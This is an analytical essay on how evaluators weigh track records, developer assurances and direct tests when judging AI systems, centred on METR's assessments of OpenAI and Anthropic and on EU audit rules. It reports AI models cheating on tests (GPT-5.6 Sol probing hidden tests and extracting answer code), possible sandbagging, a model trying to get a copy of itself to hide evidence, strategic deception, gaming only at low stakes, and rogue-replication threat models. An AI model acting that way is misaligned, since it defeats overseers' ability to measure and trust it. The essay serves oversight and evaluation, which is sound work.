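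The school-bus problem would not have appeared in Waymo's crash statistics, because nobody was hurt. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video in September, and that a media report led the federal regulator to open an investigation in October. The Austin school district lists 19 cases in a letter on the regulator's website, and the regulator thought earlier cases were highly likely. Waymo's cars carry cameras on every side, so footage presumably existed, but the public learned about the pattern from outsiders who happened to notice it.

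Unreported failures weaken a clean record. If people report only a fraction r of failures, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). When one failure in ten gets reported, a million calls without a complaint are consistent with up to 30 failures per million. For AI agents, r may be very low for the failures that matter most. A patient whose appointment has vanished will complain, but one whose details went to a stranger may never find out. The hospital can estimate r by having staff listen to a random sample of recorded calls and check what fraction of the mistakes they find led to a complaint.

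Changes in the reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025, the US government raised the threshold for reporting driverless-car crashes, so many minor incidents no longer have to be reported. A company's crash count could have fallen that summer even if its cars had not become safer.

### Whether the record still applies

Waymo's explanation of the school-bus problem shows how a new software version can undermine a track record. A feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles could make a car waiting behind a stopped school bus drive on, as if it were in the way. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release. Since Atlanta's count begins in May, some of the trouble may predate the August release.

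At about 2 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have driven some 22 million miles in those eleven weeks, on top of the 100 million already driven. Waymo combines all its software versions in one record, so if a release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 22 million miles, the rate for the whole 122 million would rise by only 18% and would still look excellent compared with the human rate. Waymo has a fair reason for combining versions, since smaller samples would make the estimates less certain. It also relies on tests and a written safety argument to approve each release, rather than on this record.

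A repaired system needs a new operating record to show whether the repair worked. Waymo said it had fixed the affected cars by November 17, but Austin's schools issued another citation after the announced fix, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

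A record from before an update still has some value. If the hospital is 99% confident that the old version stayed within the limit, and 95% confident that the update made nothing worse, it can be at least 94% confident in the new version before that version takes any calls. Most of the remaining doubt is about the update, and more data about the old version won't reduce that doubt. Salako and Muhammad cite work that uses conservative Bayesian methods to combine older records with evidence about a change in a similar way.

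An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and permissions. *R-BED* proposes tying each piece of evidence to a configuration and listing which parts of that configuration it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed parts. If the vendor lets the scheduling agent issue refunds, its million clean calls are still good evidence about bookings but not about refunds.

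An operating record is also less informative when a system is used in new surroundings. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a blizzard. The hospital's record would be limited in the same way if it opened a clinic where half the patients need an interpreter.

### Proven in use

Industrial safety standards have long let manufacturers justify a component partly by its past service, an argument known as "proven in use". Both IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, allow it. The component must have a clearly defined function and documented service in conditions close to the new ones. If the component or its surroundings have changed, the manufacturer must analyse the differences and show that the old evidence still applies.

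ISO 26262 also requires a minimum amount of service, which is 1.2 billion hours without a safety-related incident for components whose failure could do the most harm. The figure comes from the same calculation as the 3/n rule, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours and 70% confidence instead of 95%. A million cars driven for an hour a day would need a little over three years to reach it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

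A popular AI model with 100 million hours of use a day could pass the service target in 12 days. The condition about changes is harder to meet. An engineer who alters one part of a conventional brake controller can often trace which other parts the change could affect. When a developer retrains a model, millions of weights may shift slightly, and nobody can show that a particular behaviour has stayed the same. Even in conventional software, a small change can have a large effect because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, failures come from specific and unexpected combinations of events.

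The rules can still work for parts of an AI system. The program that checks a caller's date of birth is ordinary software with a narrow job. If the vendor doesn't change the program when updating the model, and the new model passes it the same kind of information, most of the program's record still applies. The hospital has good reason to prefer a vendor that puts its most important safeguards in components like this.

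### When the stakes rise

All these calculations hold only if future use resembles past use. It may not, even if nobody changes the system, because the important cases may differ from the everyday ones. A system that can tell them apart could behave well in all the everyday cases and badly in an important one. Similarly, an embezzler may keep honest accounts for years and steal only after the firm puts them in charge of the pension fund.

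A clean record at low stakes can't rule out that an agent behaves well only while little is at stake. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90% chance that an agent is sound, 9% that it is careless and fails on average once in 10,000 uses, and 1% that it behaves well only at low stakes. After 100,000 clean low-stakes uses, the chance that it is careless is close to zero. The chance that it behaves well only at low stakes has risen slightly, to 1.1%, and no number of further clean low-stakes uses would lower it, because a sound agent would produce the same record.

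A track record can't exclude the third possibility, but that is no reason to think it likely. In today's systems, ordinary weakness in unfamiliar situations is probably a more common problem. Waymo's software drove past a school bus because a rule about not blocking traffic gave the wrong answer in a rare situation, not because it had a hidden aim. But models can already recognise many tests, so they might also notice when a decision is unusually important.

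A buyer can make the record more informative by controlling how use expands. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of a release to a conservative estimate of the chance of getting through it without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how fast to expand. Under this formula, a stage that adds a tenth to the total number of uses so far has a 91% chance of finishing without a failure, while a stage that doubles the total has a 50% chance.

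Growing slowly limits the damage before someone reacts, though it doesn't make the agent any less likely to fail on a given call. Suppose the agent misidentifies one caller in 10,000, and staff need a week after the first mistake to notice it and switch the agent off. At 100 calls a day, there will probably be no second mistake in that week, but at 100,000 calls a day there will be about 70 more. A staged release is therefore worth little without monitoring that finds failures quickly.

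Adding bookings slowly also doesn't answer the argument about stakes, since a million vaccination bookings are no more serious than a thousand. The hospital has to raise the stakes in steps too. It could let the agent move routine check-ups, then cancel them, then handle scans for patients with suspected cancer. At that last step, the hospital could hold every cancellation for an hour while a nurse reviews it. The agent would be making real decisions about serious cases, but a mistake would do little harm. If the agent can tell from its instructions or tools that there is a delay, it may behave differently once the delay is removed.

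The hospital should also vary the clinics, times of day and kinds of caller at each step, so that good results don't depend on one easy setting. It should count serious cases, such as scans, separately. After 300 scan decisions without a mistake, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for scans is one in 100, however many vaccinations the agent has booked.

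## Three evaluations that combined all three sources

A hospital can give its agent more serious work in steps and check the results of each step before taking the next, but an evaluator who must decide whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe can't wait for such a record. METR has been in this position several times, and in three assessments between November 2025 and November 2026 it set out fairly clearly what it had examined, what it took on a company's word and what it inferred from the past.

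### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It wanted to know whether this model, or anything OpenAI might develop over the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster or carry out "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets and keeps the resources it needs to run without human control. METR thinks an AI takeover is fairly unlikely unless AI can do at least one of these.

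METR's direct test measured the model's time horizon on 170 tasks, ranging from short software actions to open-ended problems in AI research. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 95% interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, largely because a different selection of tasks could have changed the estimate. But a harder selection would have lowered both models' figures, so METR could be more confident about how the two models compared than about either figure.

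METR then looked for reasons the result might be much too low. Seven tasks seemed faulty, and leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The model had cheated in 14 runs, which METR scored as failures. Counting those runs as successes would have given about 3 hours 48 minutes, and making both changes would have given about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR also tried the model in OpenAI's Codex software, where it seemed to do worse.

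The evidence against sandbagging was weaker. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that it had considered underperforming. But METR thought the model could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests, and conceded that sandbagging might not have left any direct evidence.

Even the direct test depended on information from OpenAI. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint METR had been testing since the 7th was the final one. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. If OpenAI hadn't noticed the bug, METR might have published results from a faulty checkpoint.

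### What OpenAI's assurances had to support

METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model and the company. It published a summary of the answers and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them. Each answer supported a different part of the argument.

| OpenAI's answer, in summary | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|
| Nobody suppressed the relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The measured horizon could be too low, and clean transcripts would mean little |
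| The measured abilities fit the growth in training compute, and the model's reasoning is no harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR would lose a reason to think that the model wasn't hiding a large jump in ability |
| OpenAI knows of no evidence against METR's main results and has shared any technique that greatly improves performance | The model could do much more in OpenAI's hands than in METR's |
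| OpenAI doesn't rely on the model for critical safety work, and humans oversee any security-critical work it does | The model could do serious harm inside OpenAI without being any more capable |
| OpenAI has shared confidential information about the assumptions behind METR's forecast | The forecast could start too low or grow too slowly |

METR's argument left some room for error in the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Its worst-case forecast for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger. If the forecast scales with the starting point, a true horizon of about four hours would push it past 20 hours. Leaving out the faulty tasks would raise the worst case only to about 17 hours, but if the model had concealed a third of its true horizon, the worst case would rise to about 20 hours. Passing 20 hours wouldn't in itself make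 the model dangerous, but METR's argument would no longer apply.

Outsiders can eventually check the assurance about techniques, because many people try to get more out of a model after its release. The assurance about safety work is harder to check, because tests of the model's ability can't show what OpenAI lets it do. METR would have needed to look inside the company to find out. METR left the general risk of sabotage at AI companies out of the assessment, partly because assessing it convincingly might require much deeper access.

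The last answer is hardly an assurance. Readers learn that OpenAI shared something relevant, but not what it was, so nobody outside could show that it was wrong. They also have only METR's summary of the other answers. Sato, commenting on METR's earlier GPT-5 report, listed the checklist's specific language among the things METR had redacted. The exact wording matters because "no known evidence" is only as reliable as OpenAI's search for evidence. Anthropic's missing filters showed that an honest answer can still be wrong.

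If each of the five answers had a 95% chance of being true, and they were independent, there would be a 77% chance that all five were true. Because the answers came from the same company, they are probably more likely to be true or false together. METR's conclusion could also still hold if some were false. But its verdict of low risk was conditional, and quoting it without the conditions makes it sound firmer than it was.

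### How the six-month forecast turned out

To make the forecast, METR repeatedly resampled its data on OpenAI's models, which gave a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It dated the new model's ability to 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had something similar in-house by then. METR set the worst case at 13 hours 25 minutes, which 97.5% of the projections stayed below. By comparison, METR's earlier work had found doubling times of seven months over the long run and four months more recently. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes in September 2025, the seven-month rate would give about 5.4 hours by April, and the four-month rate about 9 hours.

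METR has since measured several later OpenAI models. The most useful for checking the forecast are GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public list in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it assessed in June. Smith reports the figures for GPT-5.4 on the website gentic.news.

| Model | Date | Horizon if cheating counts as failure | Horizon if cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
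| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours |

GPT-5.4 was well inside the forecast by METR's standard scoring, but only just inside it if cheating counted as success. A model from late June is a fairer comparison, because the forecast covered models that OpenAI might have in-house by April, and METR had allowed 60 days between having a model and releasing it. Sol's 11.3 hours is below the worst case, but the upper end of its interval is 40 hours, and its figure is about 20 times the worst case if cheating counts as success. METR had also switched to a larger set of tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. By June, METR could no longer measure OpenAI's models well enough to tell whether the forecast had held.

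The direct test provided most of the evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only a small advance. To forecast the following six months, METR relied on the trend and on its experience of earlier systems, which had usually done worse in real settings than on benchmarks. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated the forecast horizon as a rough upper limit on ability in real settings. It also warned that an exceptional breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend.

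### GPT-5.6 Sol

Before the June 2026 evaluation, METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version that OpenAI called "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a secret set of tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard scoring, which counts cheating as failure, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate was above 270 hours. METR didn't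 consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

A fairly small amount of cheating can produce such differences. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the four runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, these rates correspond to horizons of about 7, 20 and 56 hours.

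If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, discarding the runs where it cheated removes failures and makes the model look better. Counting those runs as failures can make it look worse than it is, because it may also cheat on tasks it could have solved. To find out which happened, METR would have to repair the tasks and run them again. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

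Before Sol, METR's tests were already becoming too easy to measure the strongest models well. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its list in February, solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cheating made this worse because it left METR with no usable data on several long tasks that could have narrowed the range.

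METR therefore turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and to the long-term trend. It concluded from these that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks and couldn't fully automate AI research.

The usual ranking puts direct tests first because the evaluator controls them, but here METR had lost control of the scoring. The trend also gave a much narrower, though still uncertain, range than the direct test's 11 to 270 hours. Seven months of growth from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.7 hours, at METR's two doubling rates, gives about 5 to 10 hours.

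But a trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it, and finding that out is a main reason to test new models. Of the two sources METR turned to, only OpenAI's scores could have revealed a jump, so METR's conclusion that Sol was unremarkable probably depended more on the developer report than on the trend. Sol might have cheated on OpenAI's benchmarks as well. If OpenAI counted that cheating as success, its scores were too high, and METR's conclusion would be even safer. If OpenAI counted it as failure, its scores could be too low for the same reason as METR's 11.3 hours.

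METR also didn't need an exact horizon to reach its conclusion, because it had to decide only whether Sol was close to doing all of AI research by itself. A company couldn't have used the same evidence to decide whether to trust Sol with a 40-hour programming job.

A hospital could lose control of its own test in a similar way if the scheduling agent writes the log that staff use to score its calls. The agent could then mark a failed booking as complete. Staff can avoid this problem by checking the calendar themselves.

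### Whether visible misbehaviour is reassuring

Sol cheated in the tests, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring in one respect, arguing that if OpenAI was catching and reporting fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR credited OpenAI for not training the model's written reasoning to look better, for monitoring its internal use of the model extensively, and for sharing the incidents.

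This is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works to some extent, but not that it catches subtle misbehaviour. Suppose an evaluator considers three possibilities equally likely: the monitoring catches both open and subtle misbehaviour, it catches only the open kind, or it catches very little. Suppose also that OpenAI had a 90% chance of finding and reporting these incidents under either of the first two possibilities, and a 10% chance under the third. After the reports, the chance that the monitoring catches both kinds rises from 33% to 47%, and so does the chance that it catches only the open kind.

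Some of the incidents offer slightly better support. In these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, so OpenAI was catching at least some attempts at concealment. But nobody knows how many others went undetected.

METR also said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, because a fall in detected misbehaviour could mean that training had improved the model or that the model had become better at hiding, and an evaluator who sees only the reports can't tell which. METR acknowledged that telling the two apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems and that ordinary testing before release isn't enough.

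Evaluators can learn more by attacking the monitoring directly. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. The fact that OpenAI caught these incidents is therefore considerably weaker evidence that it would catch worse ones, though the findings don't show that any model had used the vulnerabilities.

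### The pace of research at Anthropic

The third assessment examined a company more than a model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi, they had unreleased models' scores, interviews with staff, and figures on headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, though Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

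METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain too.

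METR could examine Anthropic's records directly, but Anthropic had made them. Two Anthropic employees collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believed these two knew the most about measuring the speed-up, and they were probably the best people to help, but a mistaken assumption of theirs could also have ended up in METR's analysis. On most of these questions, direct observation was very hard to separate from developer reports.

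The track record supplied the baseline, so any error in the baseline carries over to the result. METR listed reasons why Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster than the one METR used, the speed-up would be 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR also warned that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, which could exaggerate general progress. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

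Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from the preceding months, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. No outsider can test them, so the increase depends entirely on scores that Anthropic supplied.

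METR had also been sceptical beforehand. It explains, in a text that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked speed-up would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the speed-up after seeing the evidence, though some disagreement remained. Evidence that changes an evaluator's mind deserves somewhat more weight than evidence that confirms an existing view.

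### Why METR gave the staff polls little weight

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. An evaluator who used the polls to measure Anthropic's pace would have estimated it at six times METR's figure.

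METR called the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It had good reason to be careful, since it had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, and the developers in its own 2025 trial had believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

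Even if every answer were accurate, the polls would say little about the company's overall pace. Suppose AI makes part of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If f is that part's share of the original time, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/12]

A share of 27% gives an overall speed-up of 1.3, a share of 55% gives 2, and a share of 73% gives 3. The polls are therefore compatible with all of METR's range. In the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, one participant describes a similar limit on their own team, which can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

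### How one evaluator's observation becomes testimony

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the public version, including, as thezvi notes, the analysis of what might slow research down. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions.

METR's evidence includes documents, data and interviews, but the public has to take METR's word for most of it. To accept the conclusion, a reader has to believe both that Anthropic's data were accurate and reasonably complete and that METR interpreted them well. Someone who is 90% confident of each, and treats them as independent, should be 81% confident of both. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

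Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, so readers lose more by not seeing it than they would if METR had only reported a count. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and a second evaluator could reasonably have reached a different conclusion. This applies especially to METR's finding that nothing it saw would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. METR said that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that it wasn't confident in its assessment.

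Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence that METR didn't misunderstand the company, but it isn't independent evidence about the pace of research, because he and METR drew on the same records and would share any error in them.

Public data offer only a partial check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and anyone can examine this kind of evidence without trusting METR. But the paper came out in April, before METR's study began, and it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, not to AI doing research. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data on real work as detailed as OpenAI's. Such data would have given outsiders another comparison.

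thezvi proposes that the US Congress should obtain the full report, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A second group of qualified readers could test METR's interpretation, though not the accuracy of Anthropic's records. They also wouldn't need to publish the details that Anthropic fears would help its competitors.

METR's report persuaded many people to expect faster progress, although people inside the labs had been warning of it for some time. thezvi finds this odd, but readers had reason to suspect the labs of exaggerating, and METR had no product to sell. The value of METR's report therefore depends heavily on the group's independence.

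### METR's independence

METR and the companies have agreed different terms for different pieces of work. The table also includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, and the work of a team that METR has placed inside Anthropic.

| Work | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve METR's post, with a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
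| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Withdraw silently, and redact its own non-public information, but not veto the public report |
| Anthropic's research pace, August to October 2026 | Redact any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions |
| METR team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Make limited redactions in areas such as customer data |

METR replies that both sides in the OpenAI evaluations understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. It thinks companies can reasonably ask for such a check, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluations as robust oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block some of the conclusions. Readers can accept METR's account of these two reports and still worry about the terms, because a veto may influence an evaluator even if the company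 never uses it.

METR openly acknowledges this kind of influence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It says its need for good relations with companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Each omission may have been sensible, but together they would make the companies look a little better than METR's evidence did.

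Companies' right to withdraw silently could cause a larger distortion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part to the end, but if a fifth company had started and then left because the findings were bad, readers might never have known. METR offered this right to get companies to join a voluntary project, and there might have been no report without it.

METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations, but companies give it early access to models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing the free use might not hurt it much financially, but losing early access would hurt more. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists, 12 were produced in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models from the Chinese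 developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

The companies also have reasons to keep cooperating with METR. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for the best time horizons on METR's chart, which investors watch closely. A company that stopped cooperating would give up some influence over how and when its results appeared, and METR could still test its models after release. METR has little such leverage when it wants to study questions like the pace of research, because it can't do so without a company's consent.

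The terms have improved in some respects. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval. If they publish something Anthropic dislikes and keep their access, that will be much better evidence of METR's independence than any contract.

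### The same problems at other evaluators

Government institutes don't rely on developers for income, but they may still need their help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint did better in cybersecurity tests and became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It would have been wrong to treat the earlier result as the limit of the model's ability, even if AISI had made no mistakes. AISI discovered this because it had access to the newer checkpoint and tested again.

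In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* quotes Anthropic's reply that the deception reflected a problem specific to that version, which was too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, and based its view of that model on its own automated audits of similar scenarios.

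Anthropic's explanation may well have been right. But Apollo had directly tested only the early version, so any conclusion about the version customers would use relied on Anthropic's word. Apollo could have checked the explanation by running the same scenarios on the final model. A hospital that tests a trial version of a scheduling agent should likewise keep its scripts and recordings, and reserve some test calls for the version the vendor installs.

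## Published rules for relying on tests, reports and past models

A hospital that saves some test calls for the version the vendor installs has set its own rule for when old evidence stops counting. Governments, companies and researchers have published more general rules for judging AI models. An evaluator can compare them by asking which claims can be accepted on the developer's word, what outsiders must test, when an earlier model's results can stand in for a new one's, and when evidence expires.

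### Which rules are in force

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2025. The European Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

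The detailed duties are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the EU AI Act and demonstrate their compliance by other means.

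US rules for advanced models are looser and harder to examine. The White House has drafted a voluntary scheme for vetting models before release, but Fortune (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR.

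### What may rest on the developer's word

Every outside evaluation takes something on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much. In January 2026 they estimated when the levels would be ready, assuming for AAL-3 and AAL-4 that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Private test suites, some attacks on safeguards, interviews with key staff | Possible now |
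| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff across departments | Rerunning some company tests, looking for sandbagging, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
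| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's formal statements at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that standard methods reveal, but they would miss a model the company hadn't disclosed. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and can catch a company that reported only its favourable results. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

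AAL-3 auditors assume only that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 draws on arms-control verification and is meant to expose deliberate deception, such as a small hidden training run. It could still miss an evasion method nobody has thought of.

On this scale, METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with its checklist of unverified answers, looks like AAL-1. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research, with internal records and staff interviews, comes closer to AAL-2. A higher level means the auditors can be more confident in their findings, not that the company is safer, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

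Auditors can also be right about the thing they examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it:

- **Portfolio blindness:** auditors examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.
- **Configuration drift:** the model stays the same, but someone changes its instructions, filters or tools.
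- **Non-compositional safety:** each component is safe alone, but the assembled system isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its actions together.
- **Boundary mismatch:** a company guards its public service well and its model weights badly, so a thief could run the model without the public safeguards.

An audit of Anthropic's public product could have missed the gap in its bioweapon filters this way. A hospital would risk a similar error if it tested the agent only by phone but also let patients text it, because the agent has different instructions for text messages.

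The EU Code relies heavily on developers' reports but makes them easier to check. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The signatory must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if the AI Office asks.

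Random samples make it harder for developers to show only flattering transcripts, but five samples are too few to reveal most problems. If a model cheated in 10% of runs, five samples would include a case of cheating 41% of the time, and 30 samples would do so 96% of the time. The AI Office should therefore use its right to ask for more samples.

Evaluators' own track records also matter under the Code. Signatories must account for the uncertainty of their assessments when they decide how large a safety margin to leave, and Samwald and colleagues give the past accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A developer whose last three forecasts of a model's abilities were too low should leave a larger margin for the fourth.

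On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, including questions about independent outside evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that such requests must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company therefore has a reason to check whether its filters are on before it answers, so its reply deserves more trust than the same statement in a launch announcement.

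### What outsiders must test

Under the Code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. NPR describes outside evaluation as something the EU recommends but doesn't require. This fits the Code's voluntary status, although a company that signs has made a firmer commitment.

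The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

After a release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can publish their findings, and the company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those METR accepted from OpenAI, which gave OpenAI a legal right to block some conclusions. But a model that counts as similarly safe is exempt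 from this requirement as well.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access without listing what that means for each kind of test. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
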